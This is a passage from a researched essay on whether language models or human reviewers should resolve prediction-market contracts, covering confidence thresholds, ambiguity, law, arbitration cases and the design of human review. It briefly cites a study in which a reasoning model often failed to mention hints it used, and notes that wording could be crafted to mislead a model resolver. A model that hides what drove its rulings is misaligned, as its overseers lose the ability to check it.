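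This safety margin made a large difference in their tests. One test aimed for 85% agreement with people's choices between chatbot answers. When the researchers set GPT-4-turbo's confidence threshold from the observed agreement rate alone, it met the target in 54% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Their full method started with cheap models, passed a case to a stronger one when confidence was too low, and left the case undecided if no model was confident enough. It met the target in 91% of splits and still decided 63% of the cases.

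The researchers showed a model examples of several people's earlier choices and had it judge the new case once in each person's place. They used the average support for its answer as the confidence score, rather than the confidence the model stated. For GPT-4-turbo, this cut the average error in confidence from 21.5 percentage points to 9.5. The scores also reflected real differences of opinion. On average, 90% of people chose the majority answer in the cases the system decided, compared with 82% in the cases it declined.

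The guarantee requires the calibration cases to be a random sample of the kind of case the model will judge later, which may not be true in a prediction market. Jung and colleagues found that the method still worked on answers from chatbots that were missing from the calibration set, but the task in both sets was to compare chatbot answers. A war or an unfamiliar type of contract could make new cases differ more from the calibration set, and someone might word an announcement to make the model confident in the wrong ruling.

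The method also guarantees agreement with the majority of the people who made the judgments, whether or not that majority was right. For example, if the threshold were calibrated on UMA's votes, the method would guarantee rulings that match those votes.

The guarantee is an average over cases, without weighting them by the money at stake. A model could agree with people on 98% of its rulings and still make most of its mistakes in the largest markets. Calibrating those markets separately would help, but even if the model never disagreed with people, a platform would need 114 cases from them to be 90% certain of at least 98% agreement.

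Recent work has extended these thresholds. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a system that searches the web when its judge is uncertain and flags the case for a person only if the uncertainty remains. This suits resolution, since a further search may turn up a missing document. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes a judge that returns a shortlist with a high probability of containing the answer people prefer. It picks one answer only when it can certify the choice, and otherwise declines or escalates. If the shortlist for a contract contained only "no" and "annul", a reviewer could at least treat "yes" as unlikely.

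### Cases with no agreed right answer

The cost rule assumes that a ruling can be right or wrong, but in a true borderline case people disagree about what "right" means. For example, the rule for Kalshi's market on the top AI model of April 2026 named no leaderboard. According to *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Kalshi's choice of ranking decided the outcome, rather than a fact outsiders could verify.

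If "right" means whatever Kalshi decides, its staff have an h of 100% by definition, and p is only the model's chance of guessing their decision. If the contract had named a model as the final judge, p would be 100% by definition, and the platform would never hand the case over. In both cases, the result of the calculation depends on who has the authority to decide.

Comparing both resolvers with ordinary readers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 55% of competent readers would call Zelenskyy's outfit a suit and 45% would not. A reviewer chosen at random from them would agree with another random reader 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), while a model that always gave the majority's answer would agree 55% of the time. The cost rule would then leave the most contested cases to the model, because the reviewer costs money and agrees with readers less often. But the 55% is the share of readers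 who would say "suit", not the chance that "suit" is the correct answer.

Lail argues that a model should escalate the items it is ignorant about, not the ones on which experts truly disagree. It may predict an even split because many experts have already judged the item and split evenly, or because none have and it is guessing. Another expert opinion is informative only if the model is guessing.

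His method estimates the two kinds of uncertainty separately from existing human judgments. He tried it on 3,113 pairs of sentences, where 100 people had judged whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second. Sending experts the 10% of items with the most estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than sending them the 10% with the most total uncertainty. A much simpler rule, choosing the items with the fewest existing judgments, did about as well. Only the dice experiment tested the full method.

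Lail's goal was to predict how a group of experts would divide, so an even split counts as a good answer. A market still needs a ruling when experts are evenly split. A platform therefore has to know why a model is uncertain as well as how uncertain it is, so that it can research missing facts and get a decision when a rule is ambiguous.

### Detecting ambiguity instead of error

Disagreement between models can reveal ambiguity if they all have the facts. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models and three people the same instructions for classifying 100 texts from each of 14 studies. They measured disagreement among the models as 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of models that applied the label. This is 0 when the models all agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

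| Studies | Disagreement among models when people agreed | When people were split |
|---|---|---|
| People agreed more often overall | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| People agreed less often overall | 0.085 | 0.239 |

Two dissenters among the 13 models would give about 0.26, so the texts that divided people typically drew modest dissent from the models. When the researchers rewrote one vague set of instructions, chance-corrected agreement among people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with people. This suggests that the instructions had caused much of the disagreement. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions. Nakamura and colleagues advise leaving out models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other, since such models may dissent only because they are weak.

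The three people were the researchers, who had no training on the specific tasks and did not discuss difficult cases. Classifying a speech also differs from resolving a contract, because the speech contains everything the reader needs. Kota's split votes could have come from incomplete documents as easily as from unclear criteria. A platform could separate these causes by agreeing on a written statement of the facts, then giving it to several models with the criterion. If the models still disagree, the criterion is probably unclear.

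Agreement between models can also hide an ambiguity. Xu studied fact-checking judges that could choose "conflicting" when the evidence supported both sides. A panel of three models still picked a side on 28 of 150 claims (18.7%) that carried that label, and four newer judges working alone did so on 21% to 48%. The instructions described the label in detail, gave three examples and told the judges not to reduce such cases to one side. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, the evidence refuted the claim in general but included an exception for some patients with lung disease. The panel rejected the claim with an average confidence of 0.96.

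That verdict would have passed a confidence threshold, but a separate question might have caught it. Xu asked the judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence pointed both ways. The two judges whose answers met his standards for a valid test identified the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly taken a side. They reported a conflict in fewer than 12% of the claims where taking a side was correct.

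Even at those rates, most of the flags would be false alarms. If 20 of every 1,000 rulings hid a conflict, the question would catch about 13 of them and flag up to 118 sound rulings. Reviewers would read around ten cases to find one real conflict, which may be acceptable in large markets. Xu also warns that nobody has independently checked the "conflicting" labels his rates depend on.

Ambiguity can come from the wording of a criterion as well as from conflicting evidence. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes estimating ambiguity from the possible interpretations of a question instead of from a model's answers. For a contract, this could mean asking a model to list the reasonable readings of the criterion and then rule under each. With the Strategy contract, it would presumably rule "yes" if only the date of the sale counts and "no" if the date of proof counts too. Because the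 rulings differ, the case should go to someone with the authority to choose between the readings, even if the model answers the original question consistently.

A model could list far-fetched readings and send too many cases to people, or overlook the reading that traders later dispute. No published study appears to have measured either risk on real contracts. Measuring them would require a set of disputes that independent readers had sorted into those caused by missing facts and those caused by unclear rules.

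## When a human should have the last word

A platform might send a case to a person because the person is more likely to be right, or because nothing settles the case and someone with authority has to choose. Kota's models missed Glen Powell's appearance on *Saturday Night Live*, an error anyone could have corrected by looking up the episode. The contract on Strategy's bitcoin left no such answer to look up, because its authors had not said whether it required proof of the sale before the deadline.

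Better models weaken the accuracy argument for human review, but not the argument based on authority. A model that never missed a document or misread a rule would not need a person to check its work. However, the Strategy contract would still have two reasonable readings, and traders could still ask who was entitled to choose between them.

The choice of reviewer also depends on why a human is needed. Anyone good at checking facts can do so anonymously, but a person who chooses between readings needs a mandate from the parties or the platform, even if they read no better than anyone else.

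### The argument from authority

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some criteria leave the resolver a choice that neither the facts nor the text can make.
2. When a choice binds other people, the one who makes it must be someone who can give reasons, be held to account and be replaced.
3. A model cannot meet those conditions.
4. A person should therefore make the choice.

Dworkin would reject the first premise because he thought that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer. But the Strategy contract and Kalshi's market on an unnamed AI leaderboard still make the premise plausible for contracts only a few sentences long.

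The second premise depends on what a ruling does to the losing side. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe fixing the meaning of a contested term as an exercise of power, because it favours one reading and sidelines the people who hold another. Judges, legislators and journalists who do this are identifiable and have to justify themselves in public. In a market, choosing a reading moves money between traders even though the facts didn't require that choice. The losers can reasonably ask who decided, why, and what happens if that person keeps deciding badly. Being replaceable seems less important than the other conditions, since US federal judges serve for life and people still accept their rulings, partly because a higher court can reverse them.

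The third premise is only partly true. A platform can replace a model more easily than it can replace a human judge. A model can also write out its reasons, though they may not be what produced the ruling. Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints into questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time. People also invent reasons after the fact, so the difference is one of degree. The premise is strongest on accountability, because a model has no job, money or reputation to lose.

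This argument doesn't favour every human judge. UMA's mostly anonymous voters don't meet the conditions in the second premise either, though a Kalshi committee comes closer.

### Whether consent is enough

The most direct objection is that adults may agree to settle a dispute however they like, even by tossing a coin, so they can surely agree to be bound by a model's decision.

Two cases from Virginia suggest that people accept a decision by chance when they know beforehand that a tie will be settled that way, but not when they have asked for a judgment. In January 2018, officials settled a tied election for the state's House of Delegates by drawing a name from a bowl. State law provided for the draw, and the candidates knew this. In 2007, the state's Supreme Court removed a judge, James Michael Shull, partly because he had tossed a coin to settle a dispute over a child's Christmas visits,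 which the parents had brought to court for a judgment.

If a contract states that a model will break ties and that its choice between reasonable readings may be arbitrary, traders have agreed to something like the draw. If the contract presents the model as an expert reader of rules, they expect a judgment and may get an arbitrary choice instead. Traders also know the odds of a coin toss, but most don't know how a given model treats borderline cases.

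American law has not settled whether an agreement to let an AI arbitrate a dispute is enforceable. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, but Amy Schmitz, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that the Act's drafters were not thinking about robots. She questions whether a court would have to enforce an AI's award if no human signs off on it, even when the parties had agreed to use an AI.

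Consent is a good answer to the argument from authority when both parties understand what they are accepting, but it doesn't protect outsiders who rely on the market's price.

### Whether an operator can answer for the model

Companies are already responsible for what their software does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. A platform could accept the same responsibility for a model resolver, which would make the third premise irrelevant.

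Holding the operator responsible works for mistakes. Air Canada's published policy showed that its chatbot was wrong, so the tribunal could measure the harm. In a borderline case, the loser can show only that the model could have chosen the other reading, not that it chose the wrong one. If the operator reconsiders the choice and defends or reverses it, a person at the company has the last word after all. If the operator refuses to reconsider, it is responsible for having installed the model, but nobody is responsible for the choice.

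The objection does show that a person does not need to make every ruling. It is enough that a named person can overrule the model and must explain why they did or did not.

### Delay and cost

A right to a human decision is worth little to someone who can't afford to use it. Arbel and Hoffman point out that the Hurricane Katrina litigation over the word "flood" took years, and that critics still thought the appeals court had merely followed its pro-business leanings. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs a large share of private arbitration in the United States, told Bloomberg Government that an AI tool cut the time for simple construction cases from 60–75 days to 30–45. Those extra weeks hurt people who are waiting for money.

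This objection is strongest against reviewing every contract separately. A platform can have a person decide once that "sells by 31 May" refers to the date of the sale, then have a model apply that reading to every contract with the same wording. The cost then depends on the number of ambiguities rather than the number of contracts that contain them. For a one-off bet of $50, even one review may cost more than it is worth, and the parties would do better to agree to let a model or a coin toss break the tie.

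### What the law requires

No law appears to deal specifically with models that settle prediction markets. Several laws on related decisions require a person at some stage:

| Law | Decisions covered | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with serious effects on an individual | Steps in if the individual asks |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Complaints about how an online platform moderates content and accounts | Supervises the decision on the complaint |
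| EU AI Act, Annex III and Article 14 | AI that helps courts or dispute resolution bodies apply the law | Oversees the system and can override it |
| French Code of Civil Procedure, Article 1450 | Arbitration | Must be the arbitrator |
| California Senate Bill 574 | Arbitration | Must not delegate any part of the decision to generative AI |

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22(2) allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, if the organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed clarifying that an automated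 decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

A company could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve everything. Guidelines from EU data protection authorities therefore require review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, not just "a token gesture". In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that the agency's automated credit score was itself a decision under Article 22 if a lender drew strongly on it. A model's draft ruling could also count as a decision if reviewers nearly always adopt it.

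Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not cover a market's ruling. The GDPR governs personal data, and a ruling on Strategy's bitcoin applies to every trader alike without using data about any of them. Article 22 would be more likely to apply if a platform used a model to cancel one person's winnings for suspicious trading.

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act also places the person at the second stage. A platform may remove a post or suspend an account automatically, but if the user complains, it must decide the complaint under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff, and not solely on the basis of automated means". It must also give reasons for its decision under Article 20(5). These rules do not cover disputes over who won a bet, and small companies are mostly exempt, but they show that lawmakers thought human review of complaints was practical on a very large scale.

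The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. Annex III also includes systems "used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". According to Recital 61, this covers dispute resolution whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, and final decisions in court must remain "a human-driven activity". Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties on their own. Article 14 is binding and requires high-risk systems to be designed so that overseers can understand them, disregard their output, stop them, and keep in mind automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

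These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, including dispute resolution, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. No court appears to have decided whether resolving a prediction market counts as alternative dispute resolution.

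California's law is stricter as written. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026). Arbitrators may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record unless they tell the parties and, where practical, let them comment. While the bill was pending, law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban might conflict with federal arbitration law.

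The AAA opposed the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The AAA's own AI Arbitrator summarises the parties' submissions, asks for their comments and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and can change. It handles only two-party construction disputes that rest on documents, and both parties must agree to use it. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) read an earlier draft of the bill as barring the tool from arbitrations based in California. Mayer Brown leaves open whether consent and human review will satisfy lawmakers who want a human to keep making the decision.

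### LaPaglia v. Valve

The first American challenge to an arbitration award for relying on AI ended without a ruling on the use of AI. John LaPaglia claimed that Valve, which owns the online game store Steam, had broken competition law and made him overpay for computer games by $3,266.72. Steam's terms required arbitration. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claim together with 22 similar ones over ten days in December 2024 and ruled for Valve on 7 January 2025.

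LaPaglia asked a federal court to set the award aside. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (2025), his lawyer, Morrow, gave three grounds, including that Saydah had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. The agreement promised a neutral arbitrator, a written decision and a statement of reasons, which Morrow took to mean a decision by a human. Her argument is about who had the authority to decide, so it would apply even if the AI had reached the right result.

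The evidence that Saydah used AI to write the award was thin. He had told the parties that he used ChatGPT to write a short article for an aviation club, and that he wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galapagos. He issued the 29-page award 15 days after the last brief. It contained uncited statements that nobody had made at the hearing, including one that the children's game Roblox had succeeded with horror elements. A law clerk then asked ChatGPT whether AI had written that passage, and it answered that this was likely. A chatbot's answer about who wrote a paragraph is very weak evidence, and a person in a hurry can also make unsupported claims.

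Valve replied that the clerk's question was the only evidence of AI use. It added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer for submitting AI-fabricated citations, and that the petition quoted words that did not appear in the case it cited. The Volokh Conspiracy traced the quotation to a note printed alongside the old case report.

The judge in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* did not rule on any of this, because she dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction (US District Court for the Southern District of California, 9 December 2025). A request to set aside an award does not raise a federal question just because the arbitration involved federal law. Federal courts can also hear disputes between parties from different states, but only if more than $75,000 is at stake. The award LaPaglia was challenging was for zero dollars, and his claimed damages, even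 tripled, came to only $9,800.16.

According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award on 30 June 2025. No later ruling in the case appears to have been published. People with small claims, who would often include individual traders on prediction markets, may therefore have to raise such objections in state courts.

### A Quebec award annulled

A court in Quebec did decide the question four months later. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, an arbitrator had dismissed a clinic's C$1,225,000 claim against a health authority because it was too late. Every legal authority cited in his reasoning turned out not to exist. The court annulled the award on 22 April 2026 and ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026).

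The court annulled the award because it found that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. Legal error is not a ground for annulment in Quebec. In a translation quoted by Sookman (2026), the court relied on the maxim "he who decides must hear", which means that the parties have had a hearing only if the person who heard them also decides. The court compared AI to a law clerk, who may help as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasoning. Minor use of AI, or a few wrong references, would not necessarily have been enough to annul the award.

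The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, later said that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. If so, the decision was his, and the court may have been wrong to infer from the fabricated sources that he had delegated it to AI.

It will also become harder to infer from an award that the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect this without obvious errors. If an arbitrator adopted a well-sourced draft from a newer model without thinking about it, nothing in the award would reveal that.

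### Whether the reviewer really decides

Both reasons for review assume that the human exercises judgment. If reviewers simply accept the model's ruling, they don't improve its accuracy, and no human has chosen between the readings.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt faulty systems. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

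Part of his case came from experiments he ran with Yiling Chen. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), about 550 online workers predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested or miss their court dates. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the score alone. They also could not tell how accurate they or the algorithm had been. The participants were not judges, and they had only a short description of each defendant.

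Training does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. If the advice is right with probability p, and radiologists are correct at rate r when it is right and w when it is wrong, their overall accuracy is:

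p × r + (1 − p) × w

This is lower than the accuracy of the advice alone when:

p > w / (1 − r + w)

The last column gives that threshold, calculated from the study's results.

| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Review lowers accuracy if the advice is right more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
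| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

Even the very experienced group gave the right answer less than half the time when the advice was wrong. If reviewers of prediction markets behaved like this group, they would improve accuracy on Kota's split votes, where the majority was right about 58% of the time, but slightly reduce it on the unanimous answers with low confidence, which were right 75% of the time. Reading a scan is quite different from reading a contract, so the thresholds may differ. But the h in the cost rule should be the accuracy of reviewers who have seen what the platform shows them, and a test of reviewers working alone may overstate it.

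A wider survey, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

Other studies suggest that the problem is people's tendency to defer to advice in general. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. A platform would therefore not solve the problem by having a junior employee, rather than a model, write the draft.

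Workload can turn review into a formality even without any bias. ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that Cigna, an American health insurer, used software to flag claims for denial and had its doctors sign off on them in batches. The doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If it is accurate, the doctors were formally accountable for decisions they had not made. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely control.

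Reviewers who accept every draft a model writes are especially hard to notice in borderline cases. An auditor can check whether a reviewer caught a factual error, but when both readings are reasonable, accepting the draft is never an identifiable mistake. A platform could test for this by giving some reviewers a draft that argues for "yes" and others an equally good draft for "no". If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second ruled "yes", the draft would have moved the result by 50 percentage points, and the model would still be making much of the choice.

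None of these experiments involved resolving contracts. They are good evidence that adding a person does not guarantee that the person makes the decision, but weaker evidence of how often a careful reviewer with enough time would defer to a model.

### Who should decide each kind of case

A model can decide a case if closer reading settles it and the model reads that type of contract well enough to satisfy the cost rule. If the text leaves a choice, a named person should make it unless the parties have knowingly accepted the model as a tie-breaker.

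Filling a gap in a contract goes further than choosing between two readings, because it adds a term the traders never agreed to. The traders in the Strategy market had agreed to words that could bear either meaning. But if a statistics office never publishes the figure a contract depends on, a reviewer who picks another index is writing a new term for the traders. Annulment is safer unless the contract has a default or the traders clearly shared an understanding. A person should confirm the annulment, because it is not neutral either.

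| Kind of ambiguity | Who or what should decide | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Word with two senses | Model if a definition or the context shows the sense, otherwise a human | The text may already contain the answer |
| Vague word | Model for clear cases, human for borderline ones | Someone has to draw a line that the text does not draw |
| Conflicting sources | Model if the rule ranks them, otherwise a human | Without a ranking, choosing a source means choosing the winner |
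| Event and proof on different dates | Model if the rule covers late proof, otherwise a human | The facts are usually agreed, so only the rule is in doubt |
| Who counts as a party | Model if evidence of authorisation satisfies every reading, otherwise a human | More facts may end the dispute, but may also leave a choice |
| Letter against purpose | Model if the rules state which prevails, otherwise a human | Following either one defeats what some traders reasonably expected |
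| Gap | The contract's default if it has one, otherwise annulment confirmed by a human | Nobody agreed to the term that a ruling would have to add |

When a dispute combines two kinds, as the Iran peace contract did with its vague phrase and late signature, a model should rule only if every reasonable reading leads to the same result. For instance, if the rules had clearly required a signature by 15 June, the contract would have resolved "no" whatever "permanent" meant.

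## How to build the human review

A platform that lets a person overrule its model has to decide who can start a review, what the reviewers read, how they vote and when their ruling becomes final. Five institutions have answered these questions differently. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has a person review the AI draft in every case that uses its AI Arbitrator. Kalshi and Metaculus, a site where forecasters compete for points, rely on their own staff and appointees. For credit default swaps, a committee of trading firms votes. GenLayer, a blockchain designed to run language models, sends appeals to more models.

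| | Who starts a review | Who decides | What they work from | When the ruling is final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | Automatic in every case | One arbitrator | The parties' documents, AI summaries and an AI draft | When the arbitrator signs |
| Kalshi | The exchange | A committee of its board | The contract and its named sources | When the committee rules |
| Swap committees | A market participant, if a member agrees to take the question | Up to 15 firms, by an 80% majority | Public information about the borrower | At 80%, otherwise after outside review |
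| Metaculus | Staff, or a user who objects | Staff, or a council named for the question | The criterion and public evidence | Staff can change it later |
| GenLayer | Anyone who posts a bond | A larger group of models, by majority | The contract and the proposed answer | When nobody appeals in time |

### A person who reviews every draft

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out most of the AAA's procedure, and the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the arbitrator's part before the draft:

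1. The claimant files the case and pays $2,500. The other party has ten business days to agree to the procedure. If it declines, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. The AI picks an arbitrator from the AAA's roster, who must disclose anything that could cast doubt on their impartiality.
3. The parties take turns to file their arguments and evidence, with ten business days for each turn, and correct the AI's summaries.
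4. The arbitrator reads the summaries and the parties' comments. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award with brief reasons.
5. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft. The signed award is due within five business days of the parties' deadline for comments.

Afterwards the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typing and arithmetical mistakes.

The parties never see the draft award or the AI's analysis of the issues, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. They also agree not to call the arbitrator as a witness in any later lawsuit. A party who suspects that the arbitrator signed the draft without reading it therefore cannot compare the draft with the award or question the arbitrator. The association could easily fix this by releasing the draft with the award.

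There is little evidence yet of how well the procedure works. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that it opened in November 2025 and had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it. No later count of awards appears to be public. *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) found many lawyers reluctant to be the first to use it. Quinn Emanuel expected the AAA to add other kinds of case later in 2026, but in late October Brodies' *Could AI Adjudicators Become A Reality?* (2026) described the procedure as limited to two-party construction disputes decided on documents.

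The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says that early results show cases finishing 20–25% faster and costing at least 35% less. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to "early testing", so they are probably not based on decided cases. They also don't match the times the AAA gave Bloomberg Government, which imply a time saving of 40–50%. If both parties use all the time the rules allow, a case takes at least nine weeks.

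### Review by the platform's own people

Kalshi's markets team decides when a contract has met its criterion. Traders can submit a "Request to Settle", but the team treats it as a suggestion, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. Ambiguous or disputed outcomes can go to the Outcome Review Committee, whose members come from Kalshi's board. Kalshi's published contract terms let the exchange start that review "at its sole discretion", so a trader who thinks the team misread a rule can complain but apparently cannot require a review.

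A dispute over bets on American football shows why a right to review matters. Kalshi graded a market wrongly, acknowledged that some traders had won and at first refused to pay them. It reversed course after a journalist took up the case, help the traders would not have needed if they had had a right to review. *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* argues that a grading mistake is excusable but refusing to pay an acknowledged winner is not.

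Metaculus staff resolve most of its questions. When Metaculus expects disagreement over an important question, it can name a "resolution council", a person or small group with authority to decide. Users who disagree with a result can object in the comments, and staff sometimes change a resolution they later find was wrong. Changing a resolution is easier with points than with money, because a site can recalculate scores but would struggle to recover winnings that traders have withdrawn.

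A platform that pays out money could hold it until a short appeal period ends. If someone proves a mistake after that, the platform could pay the rightful winners from a reserve fund and leave everyone else's money alone.

### A committee of trading firms

The committees for credit default swaps decide whether a borrower has defaulted in a way that triggers payment. A full committee has ten dealers and five investment firms. Twelve of the 15 must agree for a decision to stand, so any four can block it.

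The committee decides a question itself only when nearly all its members agree. Otherwise, the question goes to three outside experts who don't trade the contracts. They read briefs for each side and hear argument. If more than 60% of the committee favoured one answer, all three experts must agree to overturn it. If support was 60% or lower, two of the three can decide.

The committees' main weakness is that their members are large firms that may hold the swaps they rule on. In a 2024 review commissioned by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, the law firm Linklaters recommended adding independent members, publishing the reasons for some decisions and giving a separate body control of the rules. It did not propose removing the trading firms, whose expertise is one reason for having the committees.

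A prediction market needs such experts less, because a careful outsider can read a contract about a suit, while deciding whether a company has defaulted requires understanding bond documents.

### Appeals to more models

In GenLayer's published design, one computer uses a language model to propose a result. Four others check it using models their operators choose, and the result is provisionally accepted if a majority of the five agree. Anyone can then post a bond and appeal, which brings in roughly twice as many computers. Further appeals enlarge the group again.

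A larger group helps when errors are scattered at random. In a borderline case it mostly makes the models' favourite reading more certain to win. Suppose 60% of the models available lean towards a reading that most traders would reject, and the system draws models independently:

| Models voting | Chance that this reading wins |
|---|---|
| 5 | 68% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 23 | 84% |

The losing trader would be paying for an appeal that was less likely to succeed than the original hearing. Kota's results suggest that adding models does little to correct errors of fact either, since combining three models gained at most about one percentage point over the best one alone. Appeals to more models can still correct an unusual result from a small sample, but they don't make a person accountable for the choice between two readings.

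### Ruling before seeing the model's answer

AAA arbitrators work from the AI's summaries, analysis and draft. Under AAA guidance from March 2025, they should check AI output against primary sources and keep control of the decision, according to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026). Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* asks how an arbitrator can check the output properly and still save time. If arbitrators save time by not studying the documents afresh, a thorough review would use up much of the time saved.

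Reviewers could instead record a provisional ruling before they see the model's decision. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including having them decide first. With 199 participants, these methods reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations of its suggestions did, but participants liked the most effective methods least.

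Fogliato and colleagues tried the same idea with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Deciding first did not lengthen the task.

Hiding the model's ruling from reviewers makes them more independent, though not necessarily more accurate. Independence is useful when a person must choose between two reasonable readings, but it is harmful if reviewers stick to their first ruling when the model has found a document they missed. A sensible order is to seal the reviewer's provisional ruling, then show them the model's sources and reasons, and require a written response to any new fact. The platform can then count how often reviewers change their minds and check whether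 the changes correct mistakes.

Splits among the provisional rulings also help identify borderline cases. Three reviewers who decide independently will split about 14% of the time if 95% of competent readers would give the same answer, and about 74% of the time if readers divide 55 to 45. That signal disappears if the reviewers talk first or all start from the same draft.

### What discussion settles

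In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Mike Schaekermann and colleagues had online workers discuss text-classification cases they disagreed about, in one fairly objective task and one subjective task. Discussion improved accuracy, but some groups never agreed. Whether a group reached agreement depended on how far apart its members started, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they discussed the case.

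Experts show a similar pattern. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (2019) followed 36 specialists through 4,543 disputed classifications of patients' sleep stages. The specialists' backgrounds, the quality of the recordings and the clarity of the guidelines all affected whether they disagreed at first and whether they still disagreed at the end.

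When the categories are well defined, structured discussion can give very consistent results. In a study by Schaekermann and other colleagues, five panels of three retina specialists graded 499 photographs for damage caused by diabetes. One panel met in person. In the other four, the members worked remotely and took turns reviewing each disputed image until they agreed. The remote panels' grades matched the in-person panel's with a weighted kappa of 0.92 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. Panels that also recorded specific features of each image needed fewer rounds of review than those that recorded only an overall grade.

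These tasks suggest what reviewers should discuss, though they differ from resolving a contract and nobody in them had money on the answer. If one reviewer overlooked a sentence or mistakenly thought the sale was in June, showing them the text or the filing should end the disagreement. If both accept the facts and the wording but disagree about what counts as a "suit", more discussion may only lead one of them to give in because they are tired of arguing.

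A form can separate these cases by asking each reviewer to state the facts, the decisive words, the possible readings of those words and which reading the reviewer chose. One round of written replies would usually be enough to expose mistakes. The panel should then vote, without fining dissenters as UMA does.

A 2–1 vote should still settle the market. If it led to annulment, a single reviewer could annul any contract.

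### Stakes, reasons and precedents

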